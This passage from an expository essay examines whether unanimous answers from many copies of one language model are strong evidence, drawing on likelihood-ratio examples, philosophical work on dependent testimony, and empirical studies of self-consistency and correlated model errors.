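(average of xⁿ over questions) / (average of (1−x)ⁿ over questions).

For large n, most questions contribute almost nothing to either average, because even a model that is right 99% of the time on a question will rarely answer it correctly a thousand times in a row. The averages therefore come almost entirely from questions that the model practically always gets right or practically always gets wrong.

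The first of three invented distributions is smooth. Accuracy x has density 3x², so the share of questions with accuracy below x is x³. A single answer is right 75% of the time, and the model does badly on few questions. The average of xⁿ is 3/(n+3), and the average of (1−x)ⁿ is 6/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)), so the likelihood ratio is (n+1)(n+2)/2. The other two distributions mix this density with questions on which the model's answer never varies.

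| Illustrative distribution of accuracy | 1 yes | 5 yeses | 20 yeses | 1,000 yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions follow the density 3x² | 3 | 21 | 231 | 501,501 |
| 5% always wrong, 95% follow the density | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.057 (1 to 18) |
| 50% always right, 5% always wrong, 45% follow the density | 5.2 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 10 |

If all questions follow the density, agreement is extremely strong evidence, even though the copies share all their weights. But if the model is always wrong on 5% of questions, a thousand yeses are evidence that the answer is no. In that case, the likelihood ratio for yes peaks at five yeses and falls back to about its one-yes value by twenty. At around 54, the yeses favor neither answer.

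Out of 10,000 questions, there are 500 that the model always gets wrong, with every copy giving the same wrong answer. Its answers vary on the other 9,500, and a thousand copies would all be right on only about 28 of them. So when a thousand copies agree, they are wrong about 18 times as often as they are right.

The reversal also happens only if the model is reliably right on very few questions. If it is always right on half of all questions and always wrong on 5%, the ratio approaches 50/5, or 10, about twice the weight of a single answer. Real models probably behave more like this. The small model that Wang, Wang and Yang tested on medical questions gave eight matching answers to more than half of them and was usually right when it did. But models can also be reliably wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong,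 with high agreement among each model's own samples.

The figure of 501,501 depends on the density 3x², which implies that the model's accuracy is below 0.1% on only one question in a billion. Nobody could check that assumption. If a developer tested the model on 1,000 questions and found none that it always gets wrong, such questions could still make up 0.3% of the total, at 95% confidence. If they did, and the rest followed the density, a thousand yeses would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and so would provide almost no evidence.

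Asking each test question a few times doesn't resolve this either. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that with, say, five graded answers per question, evaluators can calculate how accurate a majority vote would be with up to five votes. Two models can match on everything those five answers reveal and still differ for larger votes. The likelihood ratio for a unanimous thousand involves the average of x^1000, so five answers per question can't determine it either. To find out how much evidence a unanimous thousand provides, one would have to measure how often long unanimous runs are right on questions like the one at hand.

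### Evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses how unanimous evidence can lose its force. In its opening example, an archaeologist wants to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from makers who added the element during production. Those pots test positive 90% of the time, wherever they were made.

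Starting from even odds, five positive results in a row raise the probability that the pot is British to about 95%, but further positives lower it back towards 50%. A contaminated pot has a 12% chance of giving twenty positives in a row, compared with only 0.08% for an ordinary British one. This difference outweighs the rarity of contamination, so twenty positives mostly show the archaeologist that the test doesn't work on this pot.

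The same calculation applies to police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues use a figure from earlier experiments, that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimate that they pick out an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. With even odds beforehand, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

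Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law. According to the Talmud, a defendant on a capital charge went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin voted to convict. Under their model, the rule appears statistically sound, although they caution that judges who talk to one another are not independent in the way the model assumes.

A little dissent can be reassuring in the pharmacist's case too. Under the distribution in which the model is always wrong on 5% of questions, a vote of 900 to 100 for yes has a likelihood ratio of about 79 in favour of yes, whereas a unanimous yes from all thousand copies points to no. The hundred dissenting votes rule out the questions on which the model never varies. This holds only if the model is wrong every time on that 5% of questions. If it were wrong 90% of the time on them, they would also produce splits of 900 to 100.

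A contaminated pot makes the test uninformative, so the likelihood ratio falls back to 1. With a stubborn error, the ratio can fall below 1, because the model always gets the question wrong and the copies all agree on a wrong answer. A model that says yes to every question about a certain class of drugs would be a closer match to the pot. Gunn and colleagues also consider a case in which 80% of contaminated pots are British. The probability that the pot is British then settles at 80%, the same limit as in the two-level example.

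Their last example, a computer program that checks whether a number is prime, is perhaps the most similar to copies of a language model. Each round of the check uses new random choices and wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so after 64 rounds the chance of a mistake should be no more than 2^−128. But every round runs the same code from the same memory. A cosmic ray that flips one bit could make the program pass every number it tests, and Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of this at 2.6 × 10^−13 after a month. From about the 21st round onwards, that fault is a more likely source of error than bad luck in the random choices, and more rounds don't make it less likely.

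### Questions with many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, developers usually take a plurality vote, which picks the most common answer even if it gets less than half the votes. As with two answers, a large vote picks the answer the model is most likely to give, so its accuracy over a set of questions approaches the share on which that answer is right.

A vote among copies usually settles on the model's most common answer quickly. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the chance of the vote missing this answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. The number needed depends on the gap in frequency between the two most common answers. By a rule of thumb in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), 95% confidence takes up to 4 divided by the square of the gap. A gap of 20 percentage points therefore needs up to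 about a hundred samples, and a thousand samples are enough for a gap of about six points.

Bay and Yearick measured where the vote's accuracy levels off. In the records they used, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 256 times. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely changed after that, though at least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems. A larger Llama model showed the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 77% of the time and the vote was right 87% of the time, while every problem had at least one right answer among 10,000 samples.

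The small model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems. The vote got 45% right because, on another 25% of the problems, most samples were wrong but disagreed with one another, so the right answer was still the most common.

Accuracy doesn't always rise towards its limit as votes are added, either. In one of Liu's examples, every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 80% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. One answer is right 60% of the time overall, a majority vote of five is right 63% of the time, and a majority vote of a very large number is right 60% of the time again. Accuracy rises and then falls because the vote settles on the right answer to the first group of questions after a few votes, but takes longer to settle on the wrong answer to the second group, where the model is closer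 to an even split.

A system can use a right answer that isn't the most common one only if it has another way to recognise it, such as running a program against its tests or checking a proof by computer. On MATH-500, a perfect check could have raised the vote's score by at most 43 points, from 45% to 88%.

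## Does an opinion that was bound to agree count as a second opinion?

Philosophers have debated a question much like the pharmacist's, but about people who take their opinions from one another. Suppose a listener has heard one person's opinion and can tell that the next person is bound to agree. On the usual view, she learns nothing from hearing the second opinion. A few philosophers reply that people often have good reasons for following someone, and that when they do, the fact that they follow that person is also evidence.

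### A guru and his followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no training in a subject can choose between two experts who contradict each other. One obvious method is to count how many other experts side with each. Goldman worries that one of the experts might be a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, only because he does, and so are intellectually "merely his clones".

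These followers hold exactly the same beliefs as the guru, so they are equally reliable. If every reliable person deserved some weight, the guru could make his views more credible just by recruiting more followers. Goldman argues that this follows from a model of consensus that Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner published in 1981, which gives weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. He proposes instead that when a listener knows that several people's opinions are totally non-independent, no more than one of them should sway her.

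His proof uses likelihood ratios. When the guru and a follower both believe a claim, the combined ratio is the guru's own ratio multiplied by

P(follower believes it, if the guru does and it is true) / P(follower believes it, if the guru does and it is false).

A blind follower believes the claim either way, so both probabilities are 1 and the combined ratio equals the guru's. A less devoted follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also leaves the ratio unchanged, because 0.8/0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower adds support only if he is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

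A second person can meet this condition by gathering evidence without relying on the first, as another eyewitness does, or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. They can also listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first person never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. Either way, they had a chance of avoiding the first person's mistake. Agreement within a small group whose members think this way can be stronger evidence than agreement within a much larger group of followers.

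Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, quotes two philosophers who disagree about how far people should defer to those who contradict them. Both accept that the number of people who agree means little unless their opinions are independent. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, defends moving toward a trusted adviser's opinion on many matters. He holds that a further opinion should move someone only to the extent that she considers it independent of the opinions she has already counted, and calls this "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly, who thinks disagreement should move people less, writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He gives the example that the intellectual case for a religion would be no stronger today if birth rates among its followers had been twice as high.

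### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady argued in 2006 that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain his objection with the example of a weather forecaster. Some people believe whatever she predicts because they know her record. They may be bad at forecasting the weather and still be good judges of forecasters. If they expect a cold day because she does, their agreement gives an outsider more reason to expect one too.

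Suppose, for example, that cold and mild days are equally common, and that the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or hopeless (right half the time). An outsider who hears her predict a cold day should think it 70% likely. The forecaster's neighbour knows her record but nothing about the weather. He adopts her prediction with a probability of 80% if she is good and 20% if she is hopeless, and otherwise has no opinion. If the outsider learns that he has adopted it, the outsider's estimate should rise to 82%. If many such neighbours adopted it, each judging the forecaster separately, the estimate would approach 90% but not exceed it, because their agreement is evidence only that the forecaster is good.

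Coady seems right that followers can add support, but Goldman's ratio already accounts for this support. The neighbour adopts 59% of the forecaster's correct predictions and only 30% of her wrong ones, because most wrong predictions come from hopeless forecasters, whom he follows less often. So he isn't a non-discriminating reflector, even though he never looks at the sky. If the outsider already knew that the forecaster was right 90% of the time, the neighbour's agreement would add nothing.

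Jennifer Lackey made a broader challenge in 2013, which Barnett discusses through the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam. The student can't solve a problem, so he looks at the answers of three classmates who are about equally good at logic. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written the opposite. That would normally favour Beth and Chad's answer, but the student saw Chad copy from Beth.

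Lackey thinks it matters how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's answer before using it, her answer has passed a check that Anna's hasn't. If he checked only that Beth is generally good at logic, his copying is evidence of her reliability, as in Coady's example. Lackey uses the term "autonomous dependence" for relying on a source while assessing its reliability, watching for reasons to doubt it, and comparing the claim with what one already believes. For instance, two experts who accept a claim from the same new book each apply their own expertise, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one.

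Lackey agrees that Chad's answer adds nothing if he copied Beth's and would have copied anything she wrote. But she denies that we need a principle about dependence to explain this. The debate is about epistemic peers, people with equally good evidence and an equal ability to assess it. A student who copies blindly is not reasoning, so he is not a peer.

The philosopher Dellsén argues that experts should think for themselves because this makes their consensus more reliable, which helps the laypeople who rely on it.

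### Millions of people with one method

Barnett replies that blind copying disqualifies Chad as a peer if peers are people who are equally likely to be rational, but not if they are people who are equally likely to be right, a distinction he borrows from David Christensen. If Chad copies all of Beth's answers, he is less rational than she is but exactly as accurate. Anyone who uses "peer" to mean equal accuracy, as Elga does, therefore still needs a principle about dependence to explain why Chad's answer doesn't count. Barnett concedes that this is not a strong objection to Lackey, who explicitly means equal rationality.

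Everyone in his main counterexample is therefore rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people do it by the way the chickens strut. Each method is right for 90% of chickens. Everyone has equally good evidence for the method they use, and nobody ever misapplies it. A chicken walks by, and Dawn judges it female while all the others judge it male.

An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely. One of the methods must be wrong about this chicken, and nothing suggests which. Since the methods are equally reliable, chickens that only Dawn's method gets wrong must be about as common as chickens that only the strut method gets wrong. Without Dawn, the onlooker should have been 90% confident that the chicken was male, whether she heard it from one user of the strut method or from millions.

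Nobody in this story copied anyone, and each of the millions might have discovered the strut method alone. They are all as rational and accurate as Dawn. Barnett argues that their number is irrelevant because the onlooker could tell in advance that they would all give the same answer. He calls one opinion completely dependent on another if, given the original opinion, it is rational to be certain in advance that the other would follow. "In advance" means setting aside what the person actually said. When one opinion is completely dependent on another, the two together provide exactly as much evidence as the original alone.

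Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* describes three professional gamblers who have picked winning horses equally often. Two go by how the horses look on the morning of the race, so they tend to win and lose together. The third uses a mathematical system. Mulligan uses the example to criticise combining opinions by weighted average. If all three gave a horse a 70% chance, any weighted average would also be 70%, so their agreement would not strengthen the case. He instead multiplies the probabilities of the opinions, each calculated given the truth and all the opinions before it. This extends Goldman's ratio from one follower to any number of people.

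Barnett's definition also gives plausible results for Lackey's versions of the exam. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad checks her answers but never changes them, his agreement is certain and adds no evidence. If he instead has an even chance of correcting each wrong answer and never changes a right one, they agree on the right answer five times in six and on a wrong one once in twelve. An answer they agree on is then right about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for Beth's alone.

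If Chad vets only Beth's general ability, his copying adds support for her answer when the observer doesn't know how he rated her, because the observer can infer that he rated her well. An observer who already knows his rating learns nothing more from the copying. Barnett points out that if Chad fell ill and missed the exam, his good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as strongly.

So Barnett can accept most of what Lackey says about these cases while keeping the principle she rejects. Much of their disagreement seems to be over the word "dependent". Lackey thinks a belief depends completely on a source when the source is its only ground, whereas Barnett thinks it does when an observer could have predicted the belief from the source. These definitions differ because a belief can have a single source and still be hard to predict.

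### Independent opinions and noisy ones

Barnett defines two opinions as completely independent if, once the truth is fixed, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Later versions of Condorcet's theorem use the same condition. We have to hold the truth fixed because reliable people agree anyway. If Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, they must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question at least two thirds of the time, so Beth's answer is always some guide to Chad's.

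Under this definition, Beth and Chad may not be independent even if neither copies the other. If their teacher explained some topics clearly and others badly, the whole class will tend to get the same problems wrong. If Beth and Chad are independent, their agreement raises the probability that their answer is right from 83% to 25/26, or about 96%. Their agreement would be even stronger evidence if they had such different strengths that they never made a mistake on the same problem, because any answer they agreed on would then be certain to be right.

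An opinion can also be worthless as evidence without being fully predictable. In Barnett's example of noisy copying, Chad rolls a die before each answer. He copies Beth unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad is right 72% of the time, and nobody can be sure of his answer from seeing Beth's. But someone who has seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. He matches her five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so he is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors. Goldman's ratio is therefore the more general test, since it gives the correct result for both blind and noisy copying. Beth's answer would still help someone who had seen only Chad's.

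If three students work separately and a fourth adopts their most common answer, she could easily be the most accurate of the four. But her answer adds no evidence for anyone who already knows the other three answers and how she chose hers.

### Applying the account to copies

Goldman, Lackey and Barnett wrote about people, so applying their accounts to copies of a language model goes beyond what they claimed. In the simplest case, a thousand copies receive the same prompt and always give the same answer, as they would at a temperature of zero. Like the people who judge chickens by their strut, the copies all use one method and never misapply it. For a pharmacist who knows this, a thousand yeses count as one, and running more copies would not strengthen her case.

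At an ordinary temperature, each copy is more like Chad with his die. The model's most likely answer corresponds to Beth's answer, and each copy reports it with some noise. In Barnett's example the observer has seen Beth's answer, but the pharmacist has to infer the model's most likely answer from the copies.

We can change the exam to match. Suppose we can't see Beth's paper, and each student in the row behind her rolls a separate die and copies from her the way Chad does. Beth is still right five times in six.

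| Copiers who all give the same answer | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% |
| 2 | 80.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% |
| 10 | 83.3% |

The second copier's agreement adds support, because he agrees with the first 81% of the time if the first is right but only 50% of the time if the first is wrong. Half of the first copier's wrong answers come from rolling a six, and the second is unlikely to roll one too. Once nine copiers have agreed, the observer is practically certain what Beth wrote. The tenth then agrees with them 83.3% of the time whether they are right or wrong, so his answer adds practically nothing, even though nobody could be sure beforehand what he would write. As in the two-level model, agreement among copiers can't make the observer more confident in the answer than the source's accuracy allows, which for Beth is 83.3%.

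Some systems have one copy review another's answer, which looks like Lackey's double-checking. How much an approval adds depends on Goldman's ratio. If reviewing copies approve 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the ratio is about 1.19, and one approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to about 83%. Approvals from a reviewer that rejected one answer in ten at random would be no evidence that an answer was right, though the reviewer might look critical. A reviewing copy may well approve an answer that is wrong because of a mistake in the weights, since it has the same weights. Two copies reading the new book would apply the same expertise, unlike Lackey's two experts, who each applied their own.

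A copy that looks up the drugs in a database of known interactions is much closer to a real double-checker, because it might find a warning that the model never learned and so answer differently from the others. But the lookup has to be able to change the answer. A copy that said yes whatever it found in the database would be like the Chad who checks Beth's work and never corrects it.

The same agent can check one answer and merely repeat another. Barnett describes a Chad who sees how confident Beth is because she writes it beside each answer. When she is 90% confident, her maximum, he copies her. When she is less sure, he works the problem out himself. His agreement adds nothing to her confident answers but does support her doubtful ones. Barnett concludes that we should assess particular opinions for dependence, rather than the people who hold them. A developer could easily build a similar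 agent that consults the database only when the first copy's answer expresses doubt. The pharmacist would then need to know whether the agent had consulted it about these two drugs, not just that it sometimes does.

Coady's followers have no obvious counterpart among the copies, because no copy chose the model it runs on, but the hospitals that use the model did choose it. If a hundred hospitals had each tested several models and picked this one, their choices would be evidence of its reliability, just as the neighbours' trust is evidence about the forecaster. The pharmacist could use that evidence without running any copies, much as she could use Chad's good opinion of Beth if he were ill on the day of the exam.

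### What the observer already knows

On Barnett's account, whether one opinion depends on another is relative to what the observer knows, so the same thousand yeses can inform one person and not another. Suppose again that the copies always give the same answer to the same prompt, and that the pharmacist and her colleague both know this. The pharmacist has never asked the model about these two drugs. She can't predict the first answer, but she can predict the rest from it, so the first gives her all the evidence the model's opinion can provide. Her colleague asked exactly the same question yesterday and got a yes. He can predict all thousand answers and learns nothing from them.

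If the pharmacist and her colleague started with the same view of the drugs and of the model, they should now be equally confident that the drugs are safe, because he counted the model's yes yesterday and she counted it today. So an opinion may be good evidence and still add nothing for an observer who has already counted it.

A harder case is a patient who reads a thousand reports under different names without knowing that one model wrote them all. She can't be certain from the first report what the next will conclude, so for her the reports don't meet Barnett's condition for complete dependence. If she thinks separate authors wrote them, she will be far more confident than the pharmacist, only because she knows less. If she later learns that one model wrote them, she should treat them as one opinion. Barnett notes that it doesn't matter whether someone learns about a shared method before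 or after hearing the opinions.

It is less clear what she should assume before she finds out. In a comment that Goldman reports, the philosopher John Pollock suggested that when we know nothing about how two experts are connected, we may presume that their opinions are independent given the truth, and so count how many experts agree. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field very often share some third influence, even if neither influences the other. His caution seems even more appropriate for reports that AI agents might have written, because a single model can easily produce a thousand of them.

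The reports' agreement is also a clue that they came from a single source. If a thousand separate authors were each right 74% of the time on such questions, and their errors were independent, they would all reach the same conclusion less than once in 10^130 cases. A thousand reports from one model with a settled answer would agree almost every time. So even if the patient had initially put the chance of a single source at one in a million, the agreement should make her almost certain of it, unless the question was so easy that hardly anyone would get it wrong.

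## Why do copies agree, and how often are they wrong together?

A thousand reports from one model tend to agree because they all come from the same answer distribution. Their agreement is stronger or weaker evidence depending on how often that distribution favours a wrong answer. The examples so far have used invented rates, such as a model that is always wrong on 5% of questions. Researchers have measured this rate for several real models, mostly by asking each model the same exam questions many times and checking how often the answers that agreed were right.

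### Where the answer distribution comes from

When an agent writes out its reasoning before it answers, it chooses each word at random, and each choice changes the probabilities of the words after it. The probability that it answers yes is the sum of the probabilities of all the pieces of reasoning that end in yes, and the probability of each piece is the product of the probabilities of its words.

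Suppose the pharmacist's model can start its reasoning in three ways. It has a 40% chance of starting with how the liver breaks down the two drugs, and then it always answers no. It has a 30% chance of starting with their side effects and a 30% chance of starting with their usual doses, and in both cases it always answers yes. At temperature 1, 60% of the copies answer yes. If we treat the opening as a single choice, lowering the temperature makes the most likely opening even more likely, so the share answering yes falls to 53% at temperature 0.5, 39% at 0.25 and none at zero. The most common answer changes from yes to no, although the weights and the prompt are the same.

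The most likely words can lead to one answer while most of the possible reasoning leads to another. This helps explain why a vote can do better than always choosing the most likely word, as it did by 14 points on MATH-500 for the small model that Dufour and colleagues tested. Developers use "self-consistency" to mean both the method of sampling several pieces of reasoning and returning the most common answer, and the share of samples that agree on that answer.

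Some evidence suggests that most of the chance enters during the reasoning. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, 64 times each. Each question had four options, and Bahuguna recorded each option's probability as the model wrote its final letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next best option. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already fixed the answer by then. A lone dissenting copy may therefore look just as certain as the others.

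### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, all copies given the same prompt should produce the same text, an assumption used in the earlier examples. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically", because commercial services can return different texts even at this setting.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a program adds them can change the total. If we keep three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 again, and so does adding another 4. But if we add the two 4s first, we get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's score for each possible next word comes from a very large number of such additions.

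Rounding alone would not matter if the program always added the numbers in the same order. The rest of the explanation comes mainly from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises it. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users can't control who else is sending requests. When two words have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes after that word may change too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect as big enough to invalidate a benchmark comparison that ignores it.

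If the pharmacist occasionally got a no at temperature zero, that would be a sign that the model had given two words nearly equal probability somewhere in its reasoning. It would not be a second opinion about the drugs, since only the other traffic on the server differed between runs.

### When fifty copies agree

The largest study of how well agreement predicts correctness is Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. It uses 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. Each of them asked every question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from the AIME mathematics competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

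| Model | Majority answer right, all results | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right, those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with each other most often. But where at least 80% of them agreed, the majority answer was right on only 52% of questions, compared with 48% on all questions. High agreement thus multiplied the odds that the majority answer was right by about 1.2. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the multiplier was about 1.9.

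One reason for the difference is that at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on most questions, so that level of agreement did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Low agreement was more informative. Judging from the figures, the majority was right only about 35% of the time when fewer than 80% of the samples agreed. Ding suggests that further training after a model has learned to predict text may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but he did not test this.

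Many of the confident mistakes recurred when different students asked the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tried the question with GPT-4.1 got samples with at least 80% agreement and at most 30% accuracy. The students wrote their own prompts, so one unlucky wording can't explain these errors. Ding notes that a few questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would inflate the figure somewhat.

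Other answers were much less stable than they looked. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same data, comparing pairs of runs in which GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 50 times. The most common answer changed between the two runs on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even when at least 98% of the samples in a GPQA run agreed, the most common answer changed 17% of the time. A difference between the runs, such as in their prompts, is a more likely explanation than chance, because when nearly all of 50 independent samples agree, there is little doubt about the most common answer to that prompt.

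A prompt can also influence all the copies through details that have nothing to do with the question. Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders. The majority's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini's majority chose the same answer, regardless of its letter, in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models also chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even split.

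The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. The right answers were originally spread evenly over the four letters, so a tendency to avoid D should lower accuracy about as much in either order, and with only 48 questions, part of the drop could be chance. It is clearer that the answers changed with the order of the options. If a thousand copies see the options in the same order, their agreement on "B" is therefore partly due to that option's position.

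Agreement predicted correctness to some extent in all twelve combinations of model, prompting method and question set that Ding tested. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that more agreement always goes with more correctness. They were generally stronger on AIME than on GPQA, which makes sense because AIME questions have a thousand possible answers, so incorrect samples have many more ways to disagree.

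### Newer models and easier questions

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. Ding ran a smaller check on newer models from Anthropic, drawing ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7's majority answer was right on 58% of all the questions and on 64% of those where at least eight of the ten answers agreed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, the figures were 63% and 80%. Again the largest model's answers agreed most often, and its accuracy rose least when they did, though 48 questions is a small sample.

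The results are quite different on questions that models usually get right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, most of them from professional exams. They asked each question in its original form and in three altered versions, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a new order of options, instead of repeating one prompt. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

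| Consistency score | Results | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 94.2% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 66.3% |

A highly consistent answer was therefore right about 16 times as often as it was wrong, mostly because the models were right on these questions 91.3% of the time overall. High consistency raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of about 1.5, which is between Ding's results for GPT-4.1 and for GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning. Someone who sees copies agree needs to know how often the model is right on similar questions, which affects how far to trust the answer much more than the agreement does.

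Zhang, Gondara and Novikova emphasise that 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, so a filter based on consistency would let most of the errors through. This figure can sound worse than it is, because nearly 90% of all results were highly consistent, and a group that large would contain many of the errors even if errors were fairly rare in it. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

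In 78% of the consistent errors, all the altered versions produced the same wrong answer. These cases make up about 4% of all results, close to the 5% of questions on which the model in the invented example was always wrong. In that example, a thousand yes answers were evidence for no, because the model was almost never perfectly reliable when it was right. The tested models gave consistent right answers to most questions, so their agreement is still evidence for the answer they give.

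*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, also measured whether errors repeat. It asks each question with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to make an error on the second set after an error on the first as after a right answer. For a Gemini model, the ratio was 10.7. The paper concludes that most errors come from stable false beliefs rather than chance. The ratios alone don't establish this, because errors would also tend to fall on the same questions if the model guessed at random on the hard ones. Checking whether the wrong answers are the same would be a better test.

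### Why wrong answers coincide

Zhang and colleagues simulated independent samples for the GPT-4.1 data. When they spread the wrong answers evenly over the alternatives, the simulation reproduced only 34–55% of the agreement on wrong answers. Their simulation described earlier reproduced much more of it because it made some wrong answers more likely than others, depending on the question.

The preference is specific to each question. When Zhang and colleagues used one average preference for all the questions, the simulation reproduced only about a sixth of the agreement for GPT-4.1 on AIME. So copies can make the same mistake without any contact and without a general habit such as favouring small numbers, as long as one wrong answer to that question is much more probable than the others. We can't tell from the simulation why that answer is so probable, but the cause may be a common misconception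 in the training data or a flaw in the question.

In the extreme case, every sample contains the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on general knowledge and science questions for nine open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer errors on which samples disagreed, but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so a larger share of their mistakes were unanimous.

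Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors. One of them, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and uses variety among the groups as a sign of error. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors on which samples disagreed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. A score below 0.5 means the method tended to give the errors a lower risk score than the right answers. That can happen because self-consistent errors by definition don't vary, while right answers sometimes vary a little.

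Tan and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors from the same question set. The activations therefore contained some trace of these mistakes that did not show in the answers, and drawing more answers would not have revealed it.

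### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Ding's main data did not cover models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as many current models do. The effect of this reasoning on agreement is hard to measure by comparing different models, because they also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, therefore tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from each size in each mode. With four other models included for comparison, the study contains 74,944 samples.

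His main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n of the samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

collision index = sum over wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of those say 12 while two say 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if all six were different. Althoubi averages it over the problems with at least two wrong samples. He also counts the problems on which fewer than half of the samples are right, since these are the ones where a vote is in danger. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, the results were:

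| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Problems mostly wrong, reasoning off | Problems mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 12% | 3% |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 | 79% | 14% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 39% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 19% | 11% |

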